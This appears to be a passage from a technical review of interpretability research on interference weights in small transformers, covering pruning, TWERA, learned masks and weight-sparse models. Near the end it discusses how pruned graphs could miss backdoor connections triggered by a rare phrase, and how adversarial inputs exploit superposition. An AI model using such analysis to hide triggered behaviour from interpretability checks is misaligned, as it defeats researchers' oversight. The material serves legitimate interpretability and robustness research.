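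The last column also equals the exact KL divergence, with the full model's probabilities as the reference. Effectiveness overestimates it considerably when a weight moves a logit by 2, because the estimate is accurate only for small changes. If the weight adds only 0.1 to the logit at a probability of 0.1, the estimate is 0.00045 and the exact value is 0.00044.

For small changes like this, the two measures have a simple relationship:

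$$\text{helpfulness} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[sw\,(\mathbf{1}_{j=t} - p_j)\big] + \text{effectiveness}.$$

The first term is zero if, on average, the model already predicts token $j$ correctly when the source is active. If training could adjust this one weight freely, it would continue until that was true, and removing the weight could then only increase the loss. A weight to a logit is therefore harmful only if training has not set it to its own best value. This may happen because the weight shares parameters with many others, so improving it would make them worse. Training may also have stopped too early, as this model's loss was still falling when it ended.

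Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues divided the text into batches of 16,384 tokens and found that even weights that were clearly helpful on average were harmful in many batches. For weights that don't lead directly to logits, there is also no formula that is quick to compute, so they measured only a sample of them.

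### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The study's main example is the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE" from the title of an academic paper. At the token "IN", the model has to predict the final "E". Turner and colleagues split the prediction into three paths. The highest-scoring token was " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. All three paths also gave "E" a fairly high score.

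The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, the benefit term in the helpfulness formula is always zero. The weight is positive, so the logarithm is always negative, and the weight can only increase the loss.

We can use the effectiveness formula to estimate how unlikely the other paths make "utions" after "IN". The weight from "IN" to "utions" is larger than the weights from "IN" to the tokens it affects most, but about 1,000 times less effective. The average value of $p(1-p)$ after "IN" must therefore be at least about 1,000 times smaller for "utions" than for those tokens.

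When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The other top tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations of "IN". Ranking by helpfulness gave much the same order at the top.

A co-activation count would have missed this weight, since every weight from "IN" to a logit counts as used. Both ends of the connection are tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the result can't be due to a poor transcoder or a mislabeled feature. The direct path from "IN" to "utions" uses only the residual stream, so the result also doesn't depend on how the MLP stores information, which researchers still dispute. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons.

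Longer training might have reduced this weight, but it probably would not have removed interference in general, since Olah and colleagues found interference weights even in fully trained toy networks.

### Chinese text and French word endings

The largest weights are sometimes informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. The byte tokens make sense because a vocabulary of 4,096 has little room for whole characters, so the model has to write many of them in pieces. The strongest negative weights reduce the scores of Latin-script tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large positive weights are also quite helpful, and ranking by effectiveness barely changes which ones come first.

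The feature for the ends of French and other European words is harder to interpret. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens, and ranking by effectiveness moves these down the list. But some of its most harmful weights stay near the top, mixed in with helpful ones.

This can happen because, according to the formulas, a weight has a large effect only if the model gives its target a reasonable probability. Arabic tokens are improbable after a French word, so weights towards them get low scores. A token from another European language could be fairly probable but usually wrong, and a weight towards it would then be both effective and harmful. Ranking by effectiveness therefore removes absurd connections more reliably than harmful ones that look reasonable, which a researcher checking the ranking by eye could easily miss.

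Weights to features and attention scores usually have smaller effects than weights to logits, but Turner and colleagues found the same general pattern for them, as with the newline feature.

### Which weights are helpful

To check whether these examples were typical, the researchers sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra coverage of the most effective ones. They measured each weight's helpfulness over a billion tokens.

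Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size of virtual weight. Effectiveness separated them better, but only at the highest values, where every weight was helpful. In each family, the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle range, and the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss.

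We would expect this from training. Training tends to correct a weight with a large harmful effect because the weight strongly influences the gradient. A weight that raises the loss by a billionth of a nat has almost no influence on the gradient, and changing it could damage more important weights that share its parameters.

The researchers also measured a random sample of 7,765 weights to estimate how common helpful weights are overall. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no measured effect, so about 40% were harmful on average. Even when they counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of percent were helpful.

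Accidental weights could produce a nearly even split between helpful and harmful virtual weights, so the split doesn't show that the model learned something useful with nearly half of them. If a token is never correct after a given source, any negative weight between them is helpful because it lowers the probability of a wrong token, and any positive weight is harmful. A chance weight to such a token is about equally likely to be either. With enough text, many of these tiny effects would be statistically significant.

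The size of the effects is more informative than their sign. In the random sample, the total helpfulness of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. It was also very concentrated:

- 90% of the total helpfulness came from 2.43% of the sampled weights.
- 99% of it came from 13.6%.

If the same shares hold for the whole model, about 8 million weights account for 90% of the helpfulness and about 45 million account for 99%. The first estimate is fairly uncertain because it is based on only about 190 weights, or 2.43% of the sample.

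### Removing the least effective weights

Turner and colleagues also removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for training or scoring. The full model had a loss of 3.38 nats. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens would give 8.32, so the model's weights together lower the loss by about 4.94 nats.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
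|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats means that the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct token falls by about 1%. At 0.070 nats, it falls by about 7%. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse.

For the whole model, removing the smallest weights first gave a higher loss at every level of pruning than removing the least effective weights first. Pruning by effectiveness also did better within each family of weights, except for negative weights from features to logits.

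The cutoff for removing 70% of the weights was an effectiveness of about $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ nats per token. No single weight below it matters much, but all 232 million together have a measurable effect.

The cutoff is also more likely to exclude weights from rare features, because effectiveness is averaged over all text, including tokens on which the source is inactive. For example, a weight that changes the output by 0.0001 nats whenever its source is active would still fall below the cutoff if the source were active on fewer than about one token in 780,000. Reporting the effect per activation as well as the average would be useful for graphs that include rare features.

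### Why the graph is still hard to read

Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million for a single-layer model, too many for anyone to read as a graph. The transformer itself has only 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's global circuits. They doubt that a better score would remove many more weights, because so many of the remaining ones seem to be helpful.

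They suspect that the main problem is the choice of units. The same computation can need many connections with one set of units and few with another. Suppose 500 tokens end words and 1,000 tokens begin them, and the model has learned that a new word follows the end of the last one. This rule takes 500,000 weights if it is written as connections between individual tokens. If one unit represents "a word has just ended", the rule takes only 500 weights into that unit and 1,000 out of it. No pruning method could reduce the first version to the second, because none of the 500,000 weights is interference.

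Features are supposed to be units of this kind, but the transcoder only replaces the MLP. The connections from tokens to logits, directly or through attention, and the QK weights don't involve features, so even a perfect dictionary for the MLP would leave them all in place. Together they make up about 210 million of the 331 million weights, or 63%.

Some researchers now propose using a model's own neurons instead of learned features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to do several unrelated things, and that a network's mechanisms are already legible. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

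Replacing the one-layer model's 4,096 features with its 1,024 neurons would avoid the transcoder's errors, but would only reduce the number of virtual weights in the graph from 331 million to about 240 million. The neurons would still interact through a 256-dimensional residual stream, so they could still interfere with each other. A simpler graph would also need better units for tokens and attention. Turner and colleagues suggest grouping tokens by language or part of speech, and they note that each of the model's four attention heads probably does several jobs.

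### A small model, tested one weight at a time

Both measures describe the effect of removing one weight while leaving everything else in place. This can be misleading when weights cancel each other. Suppose one weight adds 2 to a logit, another subtracts 2, and their sources are always active together. The target is never correct and has a probability of 0.001. Removing the positive weight lowers the loss by 0.0009 nats, so it counts as harmful. Removing the negative weight raises the loss by 0.0064 nats, so it counts as helpful. Removing both changes nothing. If a researcher filtered out only the harmful weight, the graph would still show an inhibitory connection whose main role in the model was to cancel the removed weight.

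The totals suggest that such interactions may matter. If we scale the random sample up to the whole model and add the effects, the helpful weights lower the loss by about 6.1 nats and the harmful ones raise it by about 0.5. The net reduction of 5.6 nats is larger than the model's 4.94-nat improvement over uniform guessing. Part of the gap could be sampling error, since a few large weights contribute so much of the total, but we have no reason to expect the effects to add up exactly.

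*Matryoshka attribution* tested scoring weights jointly instead. It used a toy network, modelled on one by Olah and colleagues, that passes 128 inputs through 16 dimensions. It trained a ranking of the weights to give a low loss at every level of pruning. Removing some of the weights in this order gave a lower loss than keeping them all. Harmful weights can therefore be worth removing as a group, at least in a network of this size. Removing the least effective weights from the one-layer language model gave no such improvement at the pruning levels in the table above.

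Another limit is that the model has only one layer, so it has no chains of features across layers, which are common in the graphs that researchers want to read. Several of the transcoder's features also respond to more than one thing, which could explain part of the apparent interference between features and logits. This doesn't affect the weights that connect tokens directly to logits.

Testing every weight also takes too much compute in a large model, but Turner and colleagues think their measures could still be useful for connections to logits, where the closed formulas apply. For the other families, they expect researchers will need scores that take less compute.

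## Removing interference from the graph

Scoring every weight by its effect on the loss takes too much compute in a dictionary with trillions of feature pairs. To clean such a graph, a researcher has to use a filter that needs less compute, or train new features, or even a new model, with few connections from the start. Filtering by weight size takes the least compute because it uses only the weights.

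### Keeping only the largest weights

A size cutoff works well for a feature like the Hebrew one, whose few real connections are much larger than the rest. It fails when real and accidental weights overlap in size, as they seemed to for the base64 feature. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so no cutoff could have separated them in that model.

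*Circuit Insights* adds a check to the cutoff. Its method, WeightLens, describes features mainly from their weights. It treats a connection from an earlier feature as meaningful only if the weight is an outlier, at least 3 standard deviations from the average. For direct connections to tokens, the threshold is 4 or 4.5, depending on the model. WeightLens uses these outliers to find tokens that might activate the feature, then runs each token through the model and discards any that don't activate it.

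The check is necessary because three standard deviations is a low threshold. If the weights were normally distributed, about 22 weights from a layer of 16,384 features would exceed it by chance. But running a token through the model tests all of the token's paths to the feature together, so a token can pass the check even if the weight that suggested it is accidental. The method also works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It would find no stable description for the one-layer model's newline feature, which depends on earlier code.

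A cutoff has failed if many of the strongest connections still lead to unrelated features. Raising it would then remove real connections as well as accidental ones.

### Restricting the graph to one domain

Another option that takes little computation is to study fewer features. To study addition, Anthropic's circuit-tracing team used 10,000 prompts, one for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. Their interactive graph for 18L has 2,931 features, which form about 4 million pairs.

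The estimate for random directions shows why this helps. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, about 6,900 chance weights are larger than a real weight of 0.05 when there are 10 million sources, compared with about two when there are 2,931. The restriction keeps most of the real connections, because features that work together on sums have to be active on sums.

The team found that most of the remaining connections made sense. These connections ran from features for a single number to features for combinations such as "6 + 9", and from there to features for the sum. To interpret a feature, the team plotted its activity on a 100-by-100 grid, with one square for each pair of numbers. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as diagonal stripes, and a feature for "6 + 9" appears as regularly spaced dots.

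Better labels probably account for some of this clarity. When the team labelled addition features from examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as labelling a "6 + 9" feature as one that represents sums ending in 5. A real connection can look spurious if the feature at one end has the wrong label. With addition problems, researchers can list every possible input and check the label exactly, but few other domains allow this.

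Two features can both belong to the domain without ever being active together, so the restricted graph keeps negative weights between features that suppress each other. But it also keeps any interference among the 2,931 features, and it leaves out what those features do in other kinds of text. If nonsensical connections return as the set of prompts grows, the domain has become too broad for this method.

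### ERA and TWERA

The circuit-tracing team also proposed two scores that cover the whole graph and use data on when features are active. ERA stands for expected residual attribution. It is the average amount that a source contributes to a target, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}.$$

TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

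$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The team preferred TWERA because weak activations often mix unrelated concepts. If two features never co-activate, $a_s$ is zero whenever $a_t$ is positive. Both scores are then exactly zero, no matter how large the virtual weight is.

The table shows a worked example for the game-naming feature. In a sample of a million tokens, the feature is active on 100, each time with activation 2.

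| Source | Virtual weight | Tokens shared with the target | Source's activation on them | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 0.7 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| "Chess" | 0.5 | 25 | 4 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| English prose | 0.06 | 100 | 10 | 0.00006 | 0.6 |

The volcano feature has the largest virtual weight but drops out. The feature for English prose has a tiny weight but comes first, because it is strongly active wherever the target is. The circuit-tracing team saw this in 18L, where many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. They concluded that TWERA relies heavily on the co-activation statistics and, besides removing the large interference weights, changes which other connections look important. The English prose feature does contribute more to the target on average, so its score is correct, but it also contributes to many other targets and so explains little about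 why this one fires.

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ changes the order of a source's outputs. Without this division, targets that are active on many tokens would tend to come first. The order of a single target's inputs stays the same, because every input has the same divisor.

The division also makes TWERA unreliable for rare targets. If a target is active on only one token in the sample, its TWERA from any source is the source's activation on that token times the virtual weight. A source with activation 4 and an accidental weight of 0.3 would get a score of 1.2, higher than anything in the table. Listing the number of shared tokens next to each score would make such cases easy to spot.

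Both scores also miss some real connections, because they are zero for connections that don't show up in the sample and for negative weights that keep a feature switched off. The scores depend on the text, so a researcher can compute them on two different collections of text and compare the rankings. Large differences mean that the graph partly reflects which text was sampled.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats ERA and TWERA as approximations of effectiveness. The approximation is good if a large effect on a feature usually carries through to the output. Turner and his co-authors found that the scores were quite similar to their own effectiveness measure.

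### Testing TWERA on features that look alike

If TWERA picks out connections the model uses, a feature's connections should help predict what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic. They started with two features that both responded to the word "green" in code and mostly promoted green-related tokens. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

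The features' top TWERA connections explained the difference. The feature that mattered was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

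They then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the correct feature first, 1 means it always ranked that feature last, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
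|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes most | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus top TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The TWERA connections helped more than the output tokens did, but the test covered only 10 groups. The improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 totals 0.76 across them, so a single group in which the correct feature moved from near the bottom to near the top could account for it. The test also didn't include a list of connections ranked by raw virtual weight, so it suggests that a feature's connections are informative but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from filtering out interference.

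### A toy network with overlapping weights

To compare filters directly, researchers need a network in which they know which weights are real. The 100-feature toy network was too easy for this, because its real weights were mostly larger than the rest. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second one, whose task is to compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

for 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The matrix $A$ contains the real connections. It divides the features into 8 blocks of 16, and features connect only within their own block. Each possible connection within a block exists with probability 0.1 and has a random strength between 0 and 1. This gives about 205 real connections among 16,384 possible ones. Every entry of $v$ is $-0.1$, and each input is active 30% of the time.

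The network has to pass the inputs through only 16 dimensions:

$$h = W_{down}\,x, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{up}\,h + b).$$

The network's virtual weights are the entries of $W_{up}W_{down}$. Real and accidental weights overlap in size, as they do for the base64 feature. These results come from a partly trained network because Olah's team couldn't find a version that kept all the properties they wanted through full training.

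They compared four scores that take little compute: the virtual weight, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of co-activation. They used the loss-based definition, with the cutoff of 0.0001, to decide which weights were real. A filter's precision is the share of the weights it keeps that are real, and its recall is the share of the real weights that it keeps. For example, if there are 200 real weights and a filter keeps 100 weights, 80 of them real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

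Recall counts all real weights equally, although some matter far more than others. The team therefore also plotted precision against "loss gain", their term for the sum of the individual loss effects of the weights a filter keeps. If the 80 real weights in the example include the most important ones, they could supply 95% of the possible gain despite the recall of 40%. The scores looked much more promising by this measure. A graph filtered this way may miss many minor connections but still include the most important ones.

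### Learning which weights to keep

*Matryoshka attribution*, by Arora and colleagues, repeated this test in September 2026 with two stronger methods. Expected Gradients, an existing method, scales all the weights by a random factor between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight, using a single backward pass for all of them. It then averages each weight's sensitivity over many random factors and multiplies the average by the weight.

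Matryoshka Attribution, the paper's new method, learns a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each weight that determines how much of the weight to keep. It starts with equal scores for all weights and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of weights to keep.
2. Turn the scores into mask values that add up to $k$, by adding the same constant to every score and applying a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
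3. Run the masked network, and adjust the scores to lower its loss.

Suppose four weights have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. For $k = 2$, the constant is −0.5 and the mask values are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. For $k = 1$, the mask values are 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. The order is the same for every $k$, so the best 100 weights always include the best 50. Most earlier methods for learning masks add a penalty for each weight they keep, and need a new training run for every level of sparsity. In the paper's tests on language models, repeating such runs across many levels took about 50 times as much compute as the paper's method.

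Both methods did far better than the four original scores. When the researchers plotted precision against individual loss effects, both came close to the best possible curve. A gradient-based score did best at recovering the connections in $A$, but the learned mask gave the best results when they removed many weights together. The other methods couldn't rank the interference weights usefully.

The replication changed the toy network only by keeping $W_{down}$ fixed at random values instead of training it, because this reliably reproduced the patterns Olah's team had described. The overlaps between input directions are therefore random, whereas training can make them smaller for features that are often active together.

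The test favours the newer methods in two other ways. First, they use the loss directly and the evaluation is also based on loss, while ERA and TWERA use only activations. Second, the toy network is a poor test of co-activation scores, because each input is active 30% of the time and most pairs must co-activate often. Features in a large dictionary are active far less often, so co-activation scores can eliminate a large share of the pairs there, and their poor results in the toy network may not carry over.

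### Removing several weights at once

Because of the ReLU, the effect of removing several weights together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an output should be 0 and has a bias of $-0.1$. Two accidental weights each add 0.08, so the output is 0.06 and the squared error is 0.0036. Removing either weight brings the total to $-0.02$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The error disappears, and removing the other weight doesn't reduce it further.

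When tested one at a time, removing either weight improves the loss by 0.0036, which suggests that removing both would improve it by 0.0072. Removing both actually improves it by only 0.0036, because once one weight is gone, the other does no harm. A good ranking therefore has to account for which weights have already been removed. A mask can learn to do this because it trains with many weights missing.

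A mask can only weaken or delete existing connections, whereas training every virtual weight freely risks adding new ones. Learned features usually respond to more than one thing, so keeping some interference weights slightly lowers the loss. Olah's team therefore suggest adding a small penalty for each weight the mask keeps.

The main obstacle is size. The largest 18L dictionary would need about 47 trillion scores, or about 94 terabytes at two bytes each. Training can also fail without an obvious error. When Arora and colleagues used their method to search for individual neurons in a language model, the usual value of one optimiser setting left the search no better than chance at finding neurons already known to matter. With a larger value, the search ranked those neurons very highly. Retraining the mask with different settings is therefore a useful check.

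### Features trained to have few connections

In 2025, Drori trained transcoders on Pythia-70m to have sparse connections from the start, rather than filtering a finished graph. The median feature had about 100 connections. The project used CLTs for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the attention layers.

Each virtual weight has a mask value of 0 or 1, and training penalises the number of ones. A switch between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to calculate updates. In the dictionaries' ordinary mode, features take the model's real activations as input. In sparse mode, each feature receives input only from the earlier features its mask allows and directly from the token embeddings. Training rewards good reconstruction in both modes. It also rewards agreement between them, which should keep the sparse version from learning a completely different computation.

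Unlike a co-activation score, the mask can keep a negative weight that stops a feature from firing, because deleting that weight would make the reconstruction worse. But the co-activation shortlist Drori suggests for larger models could remove this advantage. Without the shortlist, memory use grows with the square of the number of features, so for two dictionaries of a million features each, the mask alone would have a trillion entries.

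The features and connections often looked sensible, but many features died, meaning that they were never active in a test on about a million tokens. More features died in sparse mode than in ordinary dictionaries trained with the same settings, but the ordinary dictionaries had a similar problem, so sparse connections weren't the main cause. Reconstruction was also poor, partly because errors in early layers affected later ones. Drori doubted that the graph offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, but hadn't compared the two.

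Some features had many connections because the dictionary split a concept too finely. A feature that depends on whether a text mentions an animal may have separate inputs for "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others. These connections are all real, so an interference filter should not remove them. Drori expected obvious benefits only for features with fewer than about 20 connections.

### Models trained with few weights

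A more compute-intensive approach is to make the model itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on.

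Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual dimensions of the residual stream. This discourages the model from causing interference by spreading a concept over many channels. Researchers can use neurons and channels as the units of the graph and nonzero weights as its connections, so they don't need a separate dictionary.

The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many units as possible while keeping the loss low, and fixed each removed unit at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

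The circuit for quotation marks shows how readable such a graph can be. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then uses both to copy the right type to the end of the string. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Gao's team think someone could work out this circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task.

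Other circuits are harder to read this way. The circuit that counts nested brackets has six main channels with 283 connections, and units left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. Some units in it still respond to more than one thing.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, where most weights are nonzero. The tests included a coding model from Gao's team, with Pythia-70m as a comparison.

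Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the leading models. The researchers haven't scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. To study an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed a channel for quotation type in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. They suggest using such pairs to study interference weights in dense models.

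### Small circuits that give the wrong explanation

A small circuit with a low loss may not work the way the model does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that these circuits were misleading.

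In one test, the circuit had to continue phrases such as "when Rita was at the store" with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male name. The task makes no sense, so the model should have no circuit for it. The search still found one that was right more than 95% of the time with only about 30 units. The normal version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 units.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" to match the first name. During the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 of the circuits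 reached the target loss. Many of these gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when the names had the same gender.

Individual units also changed roles. One unit indicated the gender of the first name in the reduced model, but in the original model its activity at the last token didn't depend on the first name. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly over all the words.

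Drori blames the search method, not the sparse training. Part of the problem is the final step that rescales the residual stream. Removing most units shrinks the stream, and this step then amplifies what remains, so a few weak contributions can decide the answer. Keeping the original scale made the circuits much larger but didn't fully solve the problem. Drori also set removed units to zero, whereas Gao's team replaced them with their averages, which may have given more faithful circuits.

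One reply to Drori's post reports similar problems in other pruned graphs. With many units to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The reply recommends testing a circuit by removing random subsets of the units outside it, or the subsets most likely to break it, instead of always removing all of them.

The same concern applies to learned masks on virtual weights. In the toy network, the best mask gave a lower loss than the full network. Such a mask is useful for finding the connections that help, but the masked network no longer describes the original exactly. In a language model, a researcher should also check that the filtered graph makes the same mistakes as the model and responds the same way to new prompts.

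Filtering cannot correct a dictionary that represents the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a CLT can replace a chain of steps with direct connections. Those connections are useful to the CLT, so they will probably survive filtering.

### Choosing a method

A researcher could also combine the methods, for example by restricting the graph to one domain, ranking the remaining connections by TWERA, and measuring the loss effect of only the few hundred that an explanation depends on. Negative weights would need a separate threshold test before the ranking discards them.

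| Method | Cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Size cutoff | Inner products only | Many of the strongest connections lead to unrelated features |
| One domain | One run over a set of prompts | Nonsensical connections return as the domain grows |
| ERA or TWERA | Activation statistics from a large sample of text | Rankings change with the text; features that are active almost everywhere come first; known suppression is missing |
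| Learned mask | Training, with one score for every weight | Rankings change with the training settings; the filtered graph doesn't make the model's mistakes |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | New dictionaries, plus a mask for every pair of them | Many dead features; poor reconstruction; hundreds of inputs for one concept |
| Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model | Circuits also "explain" nonsense tasks, or give different answers from the model on new prompts |

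## What happens on unusual inputs and under steering

Removing a weight from a graph doesn't change the model. If a researcher deletes the weight from a "chess" feature to a Portuguese legal prose feature because the two never fire together in a sample of text, the chess feature still writes to the residual stream and the legal-prose feature still reads from it, each in the same direction as before. Even a large sample misses rare combinations of features. The weight can start to matter when the model gets a different kind of input, or when someone changes its activations directly.

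### Rare combinations of features

In an ordinary chess article, the legal-prose feature gets 2.4 from the chess feature and 0.2 from its other inputs. The total of 2.6 is below its effective threshold of 3, so it doesn't fire. In a Spanish contract for a chess tournament, the wording might be close enough to Portuguese to supply 1.0. The total would then be 3.4, and the feature would fire even though the text contains no Portuguese. If the contract is in Portuguese and supplies 3.5, the feature should fire, but the chess feature raises its input to 5.9. With either contract, the error passes on to later features.

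An unusual input can also turn off a feature that should be active, because the largest weights between features that never occur together tend to be negative. Suppose a language model has a weight of −0.5 from a feature for Arabic to one for Korean. In a passage that mixes the two languages, an Arabic activation of 4 subtracts 2 from the Korean feature's input. If the Korean words contribute 2.5 and the feature's threshold is 1, its total input is only 0.5 and it stays off.

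Weights to output tokens have no threshold to cross, but other paths can make them almost ineffective, as with the weight from "IN" to "utions". That weight would become about 90,000 times as effective on an input that raised the probability of "utions" from one in a million to 10%, according to the effectiveness formula in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

### Small overlaps that add up

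In the earlier example with 88 active sources, most of the interference cancelled, leaving a standard deviation of 0.147, well below a threshold of 0.6. If all 88 sources had positive weights to the target, the total interference would be about 1.1. An attacker who could choose among 10 million sources could pass 0.6 by setting only the eight with the largest weights to activation 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an attack could exploit interference. A negative bias can suppress interference only while the total stays small, and an attacker can make the total large by choosing input changes whose effects all have the same sign. Features that wrongly activate in one layer then cause interference in the next, so the errors can grow with depth.

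Someone attacking a language model through its prompt has much less freedom. They choose tokens, and each token activates many features at once, including some that work against the attack. The calculation shows how little coordinated interference an attack would need, but not that any text can produce it.

### Whether interference can be set aside

Olah and colleagues call interference weights "real" in the sense that they describe genuine connections in the trained model, but regard them as essentially noise. They think researchers studying alignment can probably ignore these weights, or at least give them much less attention than other weights. They aren't fully convinced of this claim and say it "warrants serious scrutiny". They also suggest that the possibility of global analysis of a model may depend on whether the claim is true.

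One argument for their view is that training strengthens connections that reduce the loss. If a model pursues the same aim across many situations, the connections that produce this behavior should therefore be among those that reduce the loss. Accidental overlaps are unlikely to combine into a coherent plan.

But a model can also do harm without any consistent aim. Olah's team mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. These weights may be the ones to study to learn how an attacker could break a model.

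A second objection is that the claim covers only interference weights, but a co-activation filter removes any weights that look unused in a sample. If a model has learned to behave differently after a rare trigger phrase, the connections behind that behavior are useful, but they could look unused in any sample without the phrase. A researcher who accepts the claim could therefore still delete the connections that matter most for alignment.

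### Adversarial examples in toy networks

The hypothesis that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who found in 2022 that toy networks became more vulnerable to attack as they stored more features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes in practice, because some compelling theories of adversarial examples don't involve it.

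Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment by training 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. They varied how often the features were active, because sparser features lead to more superposition. Their attack moved each input by 10% of the average input's length, in a direction chosen to increase the error.

Vulnerability generally rose with superposition. It dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, which makes sense because a ReLU removes negative interference. Gorton and Lewis then used adversarial training, giving equal weight to normal and attacked inputs. The resulting networks had less superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

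Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether the overlaps predict the attack itself. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and a linear network had to pick the class with the most evidence after passing everything through a narrow layer. To move the network's answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the best small change to the input is

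$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The formula can call for changes to the evidence for a third class, if its direction overlaps with the difference between the other two.

The attacks found by gradient search closely matched this prediction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. In a layer of 2 dimensions, going from 4 classes to 8 cut accuracy under attack from 75.8% to 11.1%. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. An attack counted only if the correct answer stayed the same.

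Attacks also transferred between networks with similar overlaps. When strong correlations in the data led separately trained networks to the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with only 5% when the data was uncorrelated. Interference is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in these small networks.

### Adversarial examples in image models

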